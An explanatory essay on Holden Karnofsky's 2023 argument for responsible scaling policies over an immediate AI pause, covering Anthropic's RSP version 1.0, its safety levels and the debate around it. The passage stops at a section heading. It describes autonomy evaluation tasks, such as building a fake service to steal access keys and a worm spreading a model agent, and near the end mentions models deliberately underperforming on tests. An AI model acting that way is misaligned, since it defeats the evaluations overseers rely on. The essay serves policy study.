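# Holden Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready": the 2023 case for responsible scaling policies over an immediate AI pause

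## What responsible scaling policies were, and why Karnofsky wrote about them

*We're Not Ready: thoughts on "pausing" and responsible scaling policies* (2023) is an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who had moved into AI safety earlier that year. It appeared on 27 October on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people concerned about AI risk discuss it. Readers and colleagues had been asking Karnofsky whether he favoured a pause in AI development. He answered that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but that he was much less sure about the uneven, partial pauses that politics might produce. So he put his effort into responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which an AI company states which capabilities it can handle safely and when it must stop until its protections improve.

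The essay's argument depends on the difference between an unconditional and a conditional pause. An unconditional pause would start immediately, whatever tests of current models show. RSPs contain the conditional kind, which starts only if a stated danger sign appears before the matching protections are in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to promise a conditional pause, and in 2026 Karnofsky led the rewrite that removed that promise.

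In October 2023 Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes it as one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) he had announced that he would step back from running it to explore safety standards for AI companies, which the companies would enforce themselves at first and governments might enforce later. In July he made the move permanent, writing in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he was stepping down as co-CEO to become Director of AI Strategy. By the autumn he had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted.

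Karnofsky also had a conflict of interest, which he disclosed at the top of the essay. He was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In a comment that March, he had explained that his wife co-founded Anthropic after working at OpenAI. She had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He thought the conflict might keep him out of work on standards altogether.

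Karnofsky had disclosed these interests, but a commenter on the October essay, Greg_Colbourn, still wondered how far they explained why he favoured RSPs over pausing now. The question is fair, because a pause would have stopped Anthropic from building stronger models, while an RSP let it continue until a test found a danger. No outsider can say how much that influenced him, though he also wrote that the whole industry ought to stop, which went against that interest and counts in his favour.

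### How an RSP works

The general idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a team that tests language models for dangerous capabilities. The team described it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web page dated 26 September 2023. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language. "Scaling" there means any increase in a model's general capabilities, including increases from larger training runs and from better fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

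ARC Evals wanted a good RSP to cover five things:

- Limits: which observed capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might well be.
- Protections: which protective measures (security, limits on use, alignment methods and so on) the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch the warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and protections can't quickly catch up.
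- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its commitments, criticise them, and see that nobody changes them in a rush or in secret.

Its main example is biological weapons. A person with enough biological expertise could probably build a dangerous one already, so the worry is that a model could supply that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by walking them through laboratory protocols. A developer with an RSP would run a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do this. If it can, the developer needs monitoring, restrictions and refusals reliable enough that no user, inside the company or outside, can get the help. The developer also needs to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions.

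The developer's next step depends on which protection is missing. Without reliable safeguards against misuse, it doesn't deploy the model, even internally. Without adequate security, it protects the weights as well as it can and doesn't build more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer with both protections can continue, which matters because the same capabilities are useful in medical research. For far more dangerous capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

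All of this depends on the tests. ARC Evals admitted that the science behind them was very new, and that it might be impossible to build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

ARC Evals also warned that RSPs could increase the risk if careful companies stop scaling and careless ones don't. It therefore suggested an escape clause, which would let a company stop following its policy if less careful competitors keep scaling. Before using the clause, a company would have to believe that the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high, and have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments towards limits on everyone.

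simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, called this a "white knight clause" and argued that it kills the commitments it is attached to. Every AI company believes it is one of the good ones, so every company could invoke it. And a government too sleepy to regulate is not one whose disapproval would deter anybody. The second point is hard to answer. ARC Evals' safeguards consist mostly of owning up, and owning up restrains a company only if somebody is ready to act on the confession.

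### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic had published its own policy on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals' page, with advice from ARC Evals. The Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023), covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

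| Level | Capabilities | Needed to train and store the model | Needed to use the model, inside or outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (models of 2023, including Claude 2) | Early signs of danger, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Published model descriptions, usage policies, refusal training, misuse detection |
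| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Adversarial testing by leading experts that turns up no catastrophic misuse; automated detection; controls on internal use |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined; Anthropic promised a definition of ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

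In its central promise, printed in bold, Anthropic said it would pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The pause and the delay correspond to the last two columns of the table. Anthropic would stop training if it lacked the required security, and hold back release if it lacked the required safeguards against misuse. Anthropic used milder language in the accompanying announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), where it described a temporary pause that the system "implicitly requires" and stressed that the wish to resume would push the company to solve its safety problems.

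A model counted as ASL-3 if it met either the misuse criterion or the autonomy criterion, whether as it stood or after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests did not change its level, because someone who stole it could cheaply undo that training.

Only the autonomy criterion had a numerical threshold, 50% success on a list of tasks. Anthropic offered five tasks as placeholders, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. They included setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a worm that spreads a language-model agent across undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved to succeed far more often. A model met the threshold if it passed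 at least half the tasks. With five tasks, that meant passing three, which could take as few as three successes in fifty attempts.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold margin, in computing power adjusted for better training methods, between the warning level and the level it considered dangerous. It would test at every fourfold increase in this measure, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore increase at most fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the dangerous level.

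In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano estimated a well over 90% chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He also called the evaluations extremely rough and wanted effective independent oversight of changes to the policy. Version 1.0 required only that Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting a body of trustees, and that the company publish them before they took effect.

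Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make its own acceptable. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, and said this was meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

The policy's amendment procedures did include an exception. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could. This exception is much narrower than ARC Evals' escape clause, which an ordinary careless competitor could trigger. Even simeon_c was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

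### When a model crosses the line too early

Suppose Anthropic is partway through training a new model in early 2024. In a scheduled test, the model passes three of the five autonomy tasks. The security work for ASL-3 is unfinished, and a competent criminal group could still steal the weights.

Under version 1.0, training stops. (Had the security been ready, Anthropic would have confirmed that it was switched on and continued.) Staff then investigate whether the alarm was real, and there are three ways it can go:

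- They find that the test was too cautious and the model is nowhere near ASL-3 danger. They write new tests, amend the policy with the board's approval, and resume.
- They find that the model is close to the line. Training stays off until the ASL-3 containment measures are in place. Those are the stronger security, need-to-know limits on training techniques, and a definition of ASL-4 with tests for its warning signs.
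- They find that the model is already over the line. Anthropic locks down access to the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them.

Training can resume once the security work is finished, but nobody inside or outside the company may use the model yet. Leading experts must first spend dozens of hours on each area of danger trying, and failing, to get seriously harmful help from it. Customers keep access to existing models throughout. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause, and set no limit on how long it could last.

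Apart from the emergency exception, none of these steps depends on what OpenAI or Google does, so on paper the pause is a unilateral commitment. But Anthropic's own staff would judge whether the alarm was real, and people disagreed from the start about whether the policy could force a halt.

### Why he wrote it

By October people were arguing less about how RSPs work and more about what they were for. Campaigners had been calling for a pause since March, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for six months without larger training runs. On 14 October Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, posted *RSPs are pauses done right* under the name evhub (2023). He argued that pause campaigners had no coherent policy to offer. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending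 it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He wanted governments to make such policies compulsory, and he praised the campaigners for building public support. The title still caused offence, and Greg_Colbourn replied, "Stop building bigger AIs! It's that simple."

Some feared that politicians would hear about a sensible-sounding industry plan and conclude that nothing stronger was needed. Christiano tried to prevent this on 24 October, writing that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation and that a durable, global, well-enforced pause would reduce risk further. A day later, simeon_c asked for a disclaimer in capitals near the top of any RSP document, saying that it was not a policy recommendation.

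ARC Evals edited its page on 26 October. It had originally called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major AI catastrophes. In the new text, it claimed that RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual". It also said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

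A smaller edit came closer to addressing what had annoyed people. ARC Evals had first presented RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between those who wanted moratoriums and those who thought it too early to worry. That wording made the moratorium camp one of two extremes, with RSPs as the sensible position in between. The edited page still describes both camps, but under the heading "Broad appeal", where ARC Evals claims only that both have reason to support RSPs. ARC Evals also softened its account of what adopting an RSP would show. It first described adoption as a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" the point at which scaling becomes too dangerous, then as something that should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so.

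METR explained the edit in a footnote. Readers had worried that METR would seem to be offering RSPs in place of regulation, or conditional pauses in place of an immediate pause that could be achieved "globally and reliably". The edit changed what ARC Evals claimed for RSPs, but not their five components or how they worked.

Karnofsky published his essay the next day, making the same correction in his own name. He thought people promoting RSPs should be open about their views on pausing and regulation, so that nobody would think they were offering RSPs as a better alternative to regulation. He also worried that, because he was not campaigning for a pause, people would mistake his silence for opposition to something he would support.

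## Why he would pause AI worldwide, and why he doubted a partial pause

Karnofsky normally assumes that scientific progress is good and that people worry about it too much. He made two exceptions in the essay, for AI and for biology that could lead to advanced bioweapons, because both could do enormous damage very fast. His case for stopping AI rested on three judgements:

- **Risk.** If sufficiently advanced AI arrives relatively soon, on something like the 2023 trajectory, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers never intended), or something broadly similar, at 10–90%.
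- **Timing.** He saw a chance above 10% of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world rapidly and radically, within a few years.
- **Readiness.** If it came that soon, the protective measures would not be ready. Good enough information security could take years to build. Alignment needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, so even decades of hard work might not suffice.

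Karnofsky did not derive these figures in the essay. One commenter, Zed Tarar, objected to this, arguing that anyone who predicted that an asteroid would wipe out humanity within a year would have to show some evidence of the asteroid. Karnofsky had conceded that timelines were "very debatable" and said he tried to work on proposals that made sense to people who rejected his estimates.

Karnofsky's range of 10–90% excludes very little, but his argument depends only on the lower end, as he signalled by adding "so: above 10%". Multiplying that 10% by his lower bound on timing gives at least a roughly 1% chance that misaligned AI built within a few years ends up running the world. That is already more risk than people would accept from an ordinary technology, and later systems would add to it.

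But the range doesn't determine which policy is best. Somebody who puts the risk at 90% might oppose a pause because it would hand the lead to reckless developers, and somebody who puts it at 10% might support one because it would halve the risk. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab had made this point a month earlier in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a collection of posts for and against slowing AI. Being more or less optimistic about alignment wouldn't change the researcher's opinion of pausing, which depends on whether a pause improves the odds. So Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on what kind of pause he had in mind.

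### The pause he would choose

Karnofsky imagined a world where everyone shared his views and still held them after "deliberation and soul-searching". Governments there would stop all investment in, and work on, three things:

- general improvements in AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art, including larger language models
- production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips
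- new algorithms that could contribute significantly to those general improvements

Narrower work could continue, such as work on search or on making models harder to trick into ignoring their safety training. He admitted that nobody could draw a perfect line between this work and the work to be paused.

The hardware ban is the most drastic part of Karnofsky's design. Nora Belrose, who argued in the same debate that a pause would probably backfire, gave figures that explain it. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, without anybody training a better model. Lifting the pause would release the whole gain at once, which debaters called an overhang. A sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress because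 it leaves less time to find a problem in one generation of models before the next arrives. Karnofsky's design avoids most of this by also stopping progress on chips and algorithms.

His pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI by some amount with negligible catastrophic risk, and it would resume before anyone went past that amount. The world might therefore spend decades or more either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses. Each advance would require a scientific understanding of AI good enough to catch early warning signs quickly, which nobody had in 2023.

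This plan reverses the default of an RSP, under which a company keeps scaling until a test finds danger.

Karnofsky had not favoured a worldwide pause a few years earlier. By 2023, he thought researchers could learn a huge amount from existing models, so a pause would hold back their work less. He also thought it had become hard to rule out that a modest scale-up, or better fine-tuning and tools for an existing model, would produce something catastrophic. In his view, security was nowhere near ready for that. A thief with the model weights could keep improving the model for years, so a model that seemed safe when stolen might not stay safe. He concluded that training even slightly bigger models added noticeably to the risk.

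Belrose disputed the claim about research. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no capable model to study, and she thought their theorising achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. Her history is a good argument for having capable models to experiment on, but researchers would still have had GPT-4 under Karnofsky's pause. She needed to show that they had little left to learn from GPT-4, and her main evidence was her belief that it was already fairly well aligned.

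She also objected to the global pause itself. She thought enforcing it would very likely need a form of global government, and put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if the effort worked, compared with a risk of only 1–2% from failed alignment. David Manheim, another participant, answered that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. The anonymous researcher thought a global police state would be necessary only if research and chip-making continued, since training dangerous models would then become cheap enough to do anywhere. To the researcher, banning research and better chips, as Karnofsky proposed, looked much easier. That is a strong reply, though adding those bans makes the political task larger.

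The researcher ranked a permanent, comprehensive halt among the best outcomes but dismissed it as unrealistic. Paul Christiano took nearly the same position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, but that the current risk was low enough for a developer with a good plan for detecting danger to justify continuing. These writers disagreed less about whether a worldwide pause would be ideal than about what to do without worldwide agreement.

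### Four ways to get less than a global pause

Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a pause in 2023 would produce only a partial pause, which would leave out some countries, developers or routes to more capable AI. He described four kinds of partial pause.

If only some countries paused, researchers could move abroad and carry on scaling. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious to leave first and governments outside the pause to recruit them. Christiano called the effects of a Western halt to large training runs "more ambiguous" than those of a global pause. One of Christiano's readers asked which laxer places were ready to receive the talent and hardware, given that Silicon Valley was already about as lax as anywhere. Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate, suggested avoiding the problem by negotiating a treaty but signing it only if enough other countries did.

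Karnofsky worried about a temporary ban that covered only large training runs, while chips, algorithms and post-training methods kept improving. Such a ban could fail if a developer found a way to scale that the law didn't cover, politicians accepted protections that looked good but weren't, or people decided that the campaigners had "cried wolf". He thought progress could then be much faster than if nobody had paused, with a more intense international race.

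If the rules are full of loopholes, compliance is effectively voluntary. People who worry about the risks then drop out of AI development while those who worry less race ahead, and capabilities outpace protections even further. A LessWrong commenter on the essay applied this to the companies of the time, saying that the three leading teams all seemed serious about the risks and that a partial pause might replace them with people who weren't.

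The campaign could win no regulation, or the wrong kind. For example, legislators might restrict the release of language models but not their training. Karnofsky expected careful people to leave the field in this case too, while less careful people stayed.

All four scenarios are forecasts. Nobody had a past AI pause to learn from, so the debaters argued from treaties. Manheim could think of hardly any that had backfired, though most achieve less than hoped, and he cited the successful phase-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. His examples make the first scenario less frightening, but they are weak evidence about a badly drafted domestic law, which is what Karnofsky had in mind in the third and fourth.

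Manheim also stressed the danger of waiting. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023) he called AI an emergency, compared it to a basement fire that hasn't yet reached the attic, and warned that "voluntary compliance rarely works". But he didn't want an immediate pause either. Because treaties take years to agree, he wanted governments to start monitoring and negotiating at once, with a halt to follow in about two years.

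### A US law and an executive order

To make his doubts concrete, Karnofsky judged two imaginary American pauses.

| | An act of Congress | Executive orders |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training runs above a computing threshold set near the best models of 2023 | Scaling |
| Hardware and algorithms | Keep improving | Keep improving |
| Enforcement | Relatively weak at home to begin with, no progress yet abroad | Spotty |
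| Likely end | When science offers a convincing way to bound the risks | When the other party takes power |
| Public support | Broad, though not necessarily overwhelming | Not specified |
| His verdict | Probably a good thing | A bad thing |

The law Karnofsky liked is itself a partial pause. It covers one country, doesn't restrict chips or algorithms, and starts with weak enforcement. By the reasoning in the previous section of his essay, it should send researchers abroad and build up an overhang. He approved of it anyway, so incomplete coverage can't have been the deciding factor.

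The two cases differ mainly in durability and public backing. Karnofsky thought a law with broad support, meant to last until the science improves, would strongly signal to other countries that the threat was serious. He hoped that better enforcement, international agreement and work on protections would follow. An order that the next president cancels leaves no time for these, and developers then resume with better chips and algorithms. He could accept a partial pause only if it had a fair chance of growing into the global pause he wanted.

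The weakest part of this reasoning is the signal an American pause would send to foreign governments. Belrose expected them to treat it as a chance to leap ahead, and Karnofsky gave no evidence that they would be alarmed instead. Karnofsky said he had "very low confidence" in his verdict on the law and could easily imagine changing his mind, and he called his verdict on the executive orders a guess too.

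In the comments, Peter Wildeford doubted that a president could legally stop AI scaling by executive order. Another commenter, dan.pandori, replied that illegality doesn't always prevent such orders. The commenter added that a president could declare an emergency, which seemed at least as constitutional as the attempt to forgive student loans by executive action. Both thought such an order unlikely.

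A legislated pause has since become less hypothetical. In September 2026, after a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, went viral, Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was working to introduce legislation to pause AI development. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". This is some of the cross-party concern that Karnofsky's better case would need, but legislators could share that concern and still be far from voting for a pause.

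In 2023 Karnofsky had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy himself. But he wrote in a footnote that "at least someone" should be advocating a pause, since the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised and which partial victories were likely. Greg_Colbourn wanted him to do much more, given his influence over where Open Philanthropy sent hundreds of millions of dollars. The anonymous lab researcher wanted less, guessing that a mass campaign has about five words to make its case and that its pressure would push companies to favour safety work that looks good over work that is good.

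### Would the public support it?

Geoffrey Miller thought Karnofsky had underestimated public support for a pause. He wrote that recent surveys suggested considerable support for a strongly enforced global pause, and that campaigners should use it. He also thought the effective altruism movement relied too much on formal regulation. If ordinary people came to see the pursuit of human-level AI as reckless, he argued, they could stigmatise its researchers, funders and suppliers until the industry shut down, perhaps for decades, and with fewer loopholes than a law.

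A commenter, kokotajlod, replied that the companies were already too powerful for an informal backlash to slow them much. Miller answered by comparing a few thousand people with eight billion, and tens of billions of dollars with $360 trillion in global assets. But size is a poor measure of political power, and stigma has the same defect as rules full of loopholes, because it drives away the researchers who care what others think of them and leaves those who don't.

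Ryan Greenblatt thought the public might support a pause on scaling, but he doubted that it would support the hardware ban in Karnofsky's version. The surveys had not separated the two. He wrote that a ban strong enough to last more than ten years would "effectively dismantle companies like nvidia" and badly damage the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, causing large job losses and a fall in the stock market. He acknowledged that he might be overestimating how much hardware production would have to stop. Nick K. suggested that the damage would depend on the details. For example, governments could require new chips that let them monitor large training runs, and today's manufacturers might keep their lead by making them.

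Of these points, Greenblatt's most weakens the case for the ideal pause. A long pause becomes more dangerous to end each year unless it includes the hardware ban. But the ban would threaten some of the world's most valuable companies, and public support for "slowing AI" may not extend to that.

### How a worried person could prefer regulation to a pause

Connor Leahy had recently shared a post claiming that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. One LessWrong commenter objected that many of these people thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%, and gave some personal estimates, labelled "not well considered":

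| If this happens | Risk of catastrophe | Below the baseline by |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no particular policy assumed | 35% | |
| An executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% | 10 points |
| A 2024 law creates a good regulator that enforces something like RSPs and requires developers to argue that their systems are safe | 5% | 30 points |
| Strong international coordination pauses all AI progress for ten years or more, starting with hardware | 3% | 32 points |

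Somebody who puts the risk at 35% is very worried, but on these figures the regulator would achieve nearly as much as the global pause and three times as much as the executive order. Campaigning for the law would therefore be the better bet even if it were only half as likely to succeed as campaigning for the order. This is partly because the regulator would stop development where that seemed necessary, so its 5% already includes some pauses. That figure is for a regulator with legal powers, not for companies following RSPs voluntarily.

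The gaps in the table exaggerate each policy's effect because, as the commenter pointed out, the estimates also reflect what else would likely be true if the policy were adopted. A country that passes a good AI law in 2024 is probably handling AI well in other ways, which account for some of the 30 points. The commenter also expected risk to be lower if there were an executive order, while Karnofsky thought his version would do harm, although he was describing an order that would be poorly enforced and likely reversed.

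A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* gave very different numbers, estimating that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60% to 50%. The commenter's reasons were that alignment might be too hard to solve in the time a treaty would provide and that treaties are hard to enforce. Someone who replied to the 35% commenter rejected the idea of a regulator that stops development when stopping appears necessary, arguing that it already appeared necessary and that everyone might die before the need became clear.

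## The case for responsible scaling policies as a compromise, and the objections

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could build a big coalition around the pause he wanted, because people's views on AI risk were "all over the map". He looked for a policy that people who rejected an immediate pause could still support. Karnofsky had three groups in mind:

- people who think the catastrophic risks are far off, far-fetched or ridiculous
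- people who think the risks are real and near, but expect security and alignment to keep up, partly because researchers can do better safety work on more advanced models
- people who think the risks are real and near but fairly small, and care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries

Karnofsky thought people with different views on AI risk should all support RSPs. Sceptics give up very little, because a company never has to stop if dangerous capabilities never appear. Optimists about safety research get the stronger models they want to study, as long as protections keep up. People worried about foreign rivals have less reason to agree, because a conditional pause would start just as a model became powerful enough to matter in that competition. They would probably want an escape clause before accepting it.

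The 2024 reference post *The current state of RSPs* also argues that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

### From company promises to law

Karnofsky hoped that RSPs would get all these groups to agree that pausing is right under some conditions. A group could accept those conditions without accepting that they are the only ones. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that the world needs to prepare for a pause, since people could revise the conditions later. He also expected a broader consensus to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

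He also argued for learning by trial and error. Good AI regulation is very hard to design, and even his ideal global pause would have been a huge challenge to work out in detail, so he wanted somebody to attempt part of the job, find the flaws and try again. A company that tests its models every few months finds out which tests give false alarms and how long a security upgrade takes, which legislators would otherwise have to guess.

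Karnofsky wrote that "regulation will be necessary to contain AI risks (RSPs alone are not enough)", and that the law should almost certainly end up stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. METR likewise described RSPs as a first step that safety-concerned companies could take on their own.

Hubinger had described the route from company policy to law in more detail two weeks earlier. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, evhub distinguished capability evaluations, which test what a model could do if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought developers could do the first kind reliably, with careful work, but that nobody yet knew how to do the second. His plan allowed for that:

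1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets.
2. While models are fairly weak, companies rely on capability evaluations to show that a model couldn't seize control even if it tried.
3. For stronger models, companies openly leave a blank in their policies where the safety test should go.
4. Governments use the company policies as the basis for binding law.
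5. Researchers learn to understand the inside of a model well enough to fill the blank, and governments make that test compulsory. Developers who can't pass it have to stop scaling until they can.

Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast. He thought companies would more readily give up future profits than present ones, so it was best to get their promises early. He also thought governments were good at dealing with industries where 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are charging ahead. When he wrote, only Anthropic had published an RSP. In 2025 a commenter objected that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs enforced through regulation, perhaps internationally, might be. Hubinger answered, correctly, that his plan already included government action, though readers who saw only the title could easily have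 missed this.

Christiano also judged RSPs largely by their effect on regulation. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he expected them to give lawmakers a policy to improve on and information about what companies already do, and to make serious precautions seem more legitimate. He would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they made regulation harder.

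He also estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter found this wild, arguing that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, and that a very good RSP would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. After someone else cited the large effects of safety rules for nuclear power, medicines and workplaces, the commenter raised their estimate of how much strong AI regulation could reduce the risk, but only from about 1.15-fold to 1.25-fold. If the risk starts at about 60%, as the commenter estimated, a tenfold cut would leave 6% and a 1.25-fold cut 48%. Both estimates assume regulation, not just voluntary action by companies.

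### Who was the compromise with?

In a heading, Karnofsky called RSPs "a robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine". Siméon Campos, who posted as simeon_c, replied that the strong pushback against RSPs showed this to be wrong. Another commenter, Malo, suggested that Karnofsky meant only the three groups he had listed, all of them less worried than he was. A further commenter replied that calling something a compromise is meaningless if it dismisses "one entire side" of the people who disagree. The commenter joked that global limits on computing power would also be a robustly good compromise if one counted only people more pessimistic than the commenter.

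Karnofsky confirmed Malo's reading. He thought that, as things stood, compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. This is a reasonable judgement about whose support he needed, because campaigners for a pause were unlikely to block a conditional one if it was all they could get, whereas sceptics could block almost anything. But Karnofsky also wanted laws stricter than the companies' own rules, and the people most likely to campaign for those were the ones his compromise left out. His reply didn't address the risk of losing their support by offending them.

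Another commenter objected to compromising at all. If someone wants to kill you, the commenter wrote, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. The comparison was extreme, but the commenter thought it was close to reality because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself put the chance of AI causing a massive catastrophe or ending the human race at 10–25%. From the viewpoint of people who never agreed to that risk, a "middle ground" makes continuing the race look sensible.

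Karnofsky answered that he wasn't assuming compromise was best. He counted it in a policy's favour, other things being equal, because a compromise can unite more people. That explains why he used the word, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint that the people who bear the risk had no part in the bargain. A broader coalition of companies, officials and researchers doesn't change that. Karnofsky could have said, correctly, that refusing to bargain wouldn't stop the companies either, but that would defend RSPs as a way to limit a wrong rather than as a fair settlement.

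The name drew similar objections. One participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* felt "a bit paranoid" about people redefining terms in AI safety, as had already happened with "AI alignment". Christiano partly agreed. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible", but he cared more about the substance of the policies than their name. Campos proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would at least have made it clear to politicians that nobody was enforcing the policies.

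### Could RSPs weaken the case for stricter laws?

Karnofsky recognised that governments might see RSPs as sufficient, and then pass no laws or just copy the companies' rules. He argued that if there is strong political support for going well beyond what companies want, politicians will treat an industry standard as the minimum. If there isn't, an industry standard that includes conditional pauses would be a major benefit. He therefore judged the risk "relatively low and worth it".

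Karnofsky's argument takes the level of political support for strict rules as given, but the critics feared that RSPs would reduce it. A legislator who is undecided about strict rules might lose interest on hearing that companies already have a safety plan. The argument gives no reason to think this unlikely.

Some campaigners said RSPs were already weakening political support for stronger measures. Leahy and Gabe, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), wrote that people had repeatedly told them they were a minority voice in AI safety and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They said AI developers used this against them, and that Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Christiano had the opposite impression, because the people he knew with more policy expertise broadly agreed that RSPs would probably help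 efforts to regulate. Both accounts come from private conversations with people the writers happened to meet, so they don't settle how RSPs affected political support.

Campos thought the policies themselves would mislead politicians. He explained in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that companies in most dangerous industries first state how much risk is acceptable and then show that their risk is below that level. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Anthropic had set no such limit. It said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

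He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about the yearly risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system, and some put it above 1%, even as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence, but the complaint does not depend on it, because a politician who reads an RSP cannot tell how much risk remains when a company follows the policy perfectly.

Hubinger found Campos's post frustrating. He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but thought the disagreement was over whether putting RSPs into law would make better laws easier or harder to pass later. Campos thought there was too little time to correct a weak law before the risks rose. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic impact to create repeated opportunities for new laws. Karnofsky's plan to start with some conditions and tighten them later depends on Hubinger being right about this.

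Another commenter worried that companies would aim to pass the tests rather than make their models safe. If alignment is hard and the tests miss the most frightening behaviour, a pass makes a dangerous model look safe, and the commenter thought RSPs might then be worse than nothing. Karnofsky replied by pointing to his earlier remarks that it felt "icky" to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for sufficient progress. But the commenter was denying that RSPs would be an improvement in those circumstances. A stricter law would have the same problem if regulators used the same tests.

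Some critics wanted regulators to make companies prove that scaling was safe, rather than let them continue until somebody found danger. A defender replied that a good RSP already does this, because the company has to make a high-quality safety argument before each risky step. Anthropic's argument at the time was that its tests showed no ASL-3 capabilities. The defender thought this was good enough to keep the overall risk below 1%, but expected the argument to fail eventually, perhaps because capabilities jumped between tests or models learned to underperform on purpose.

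### Saying openly what you would prefer

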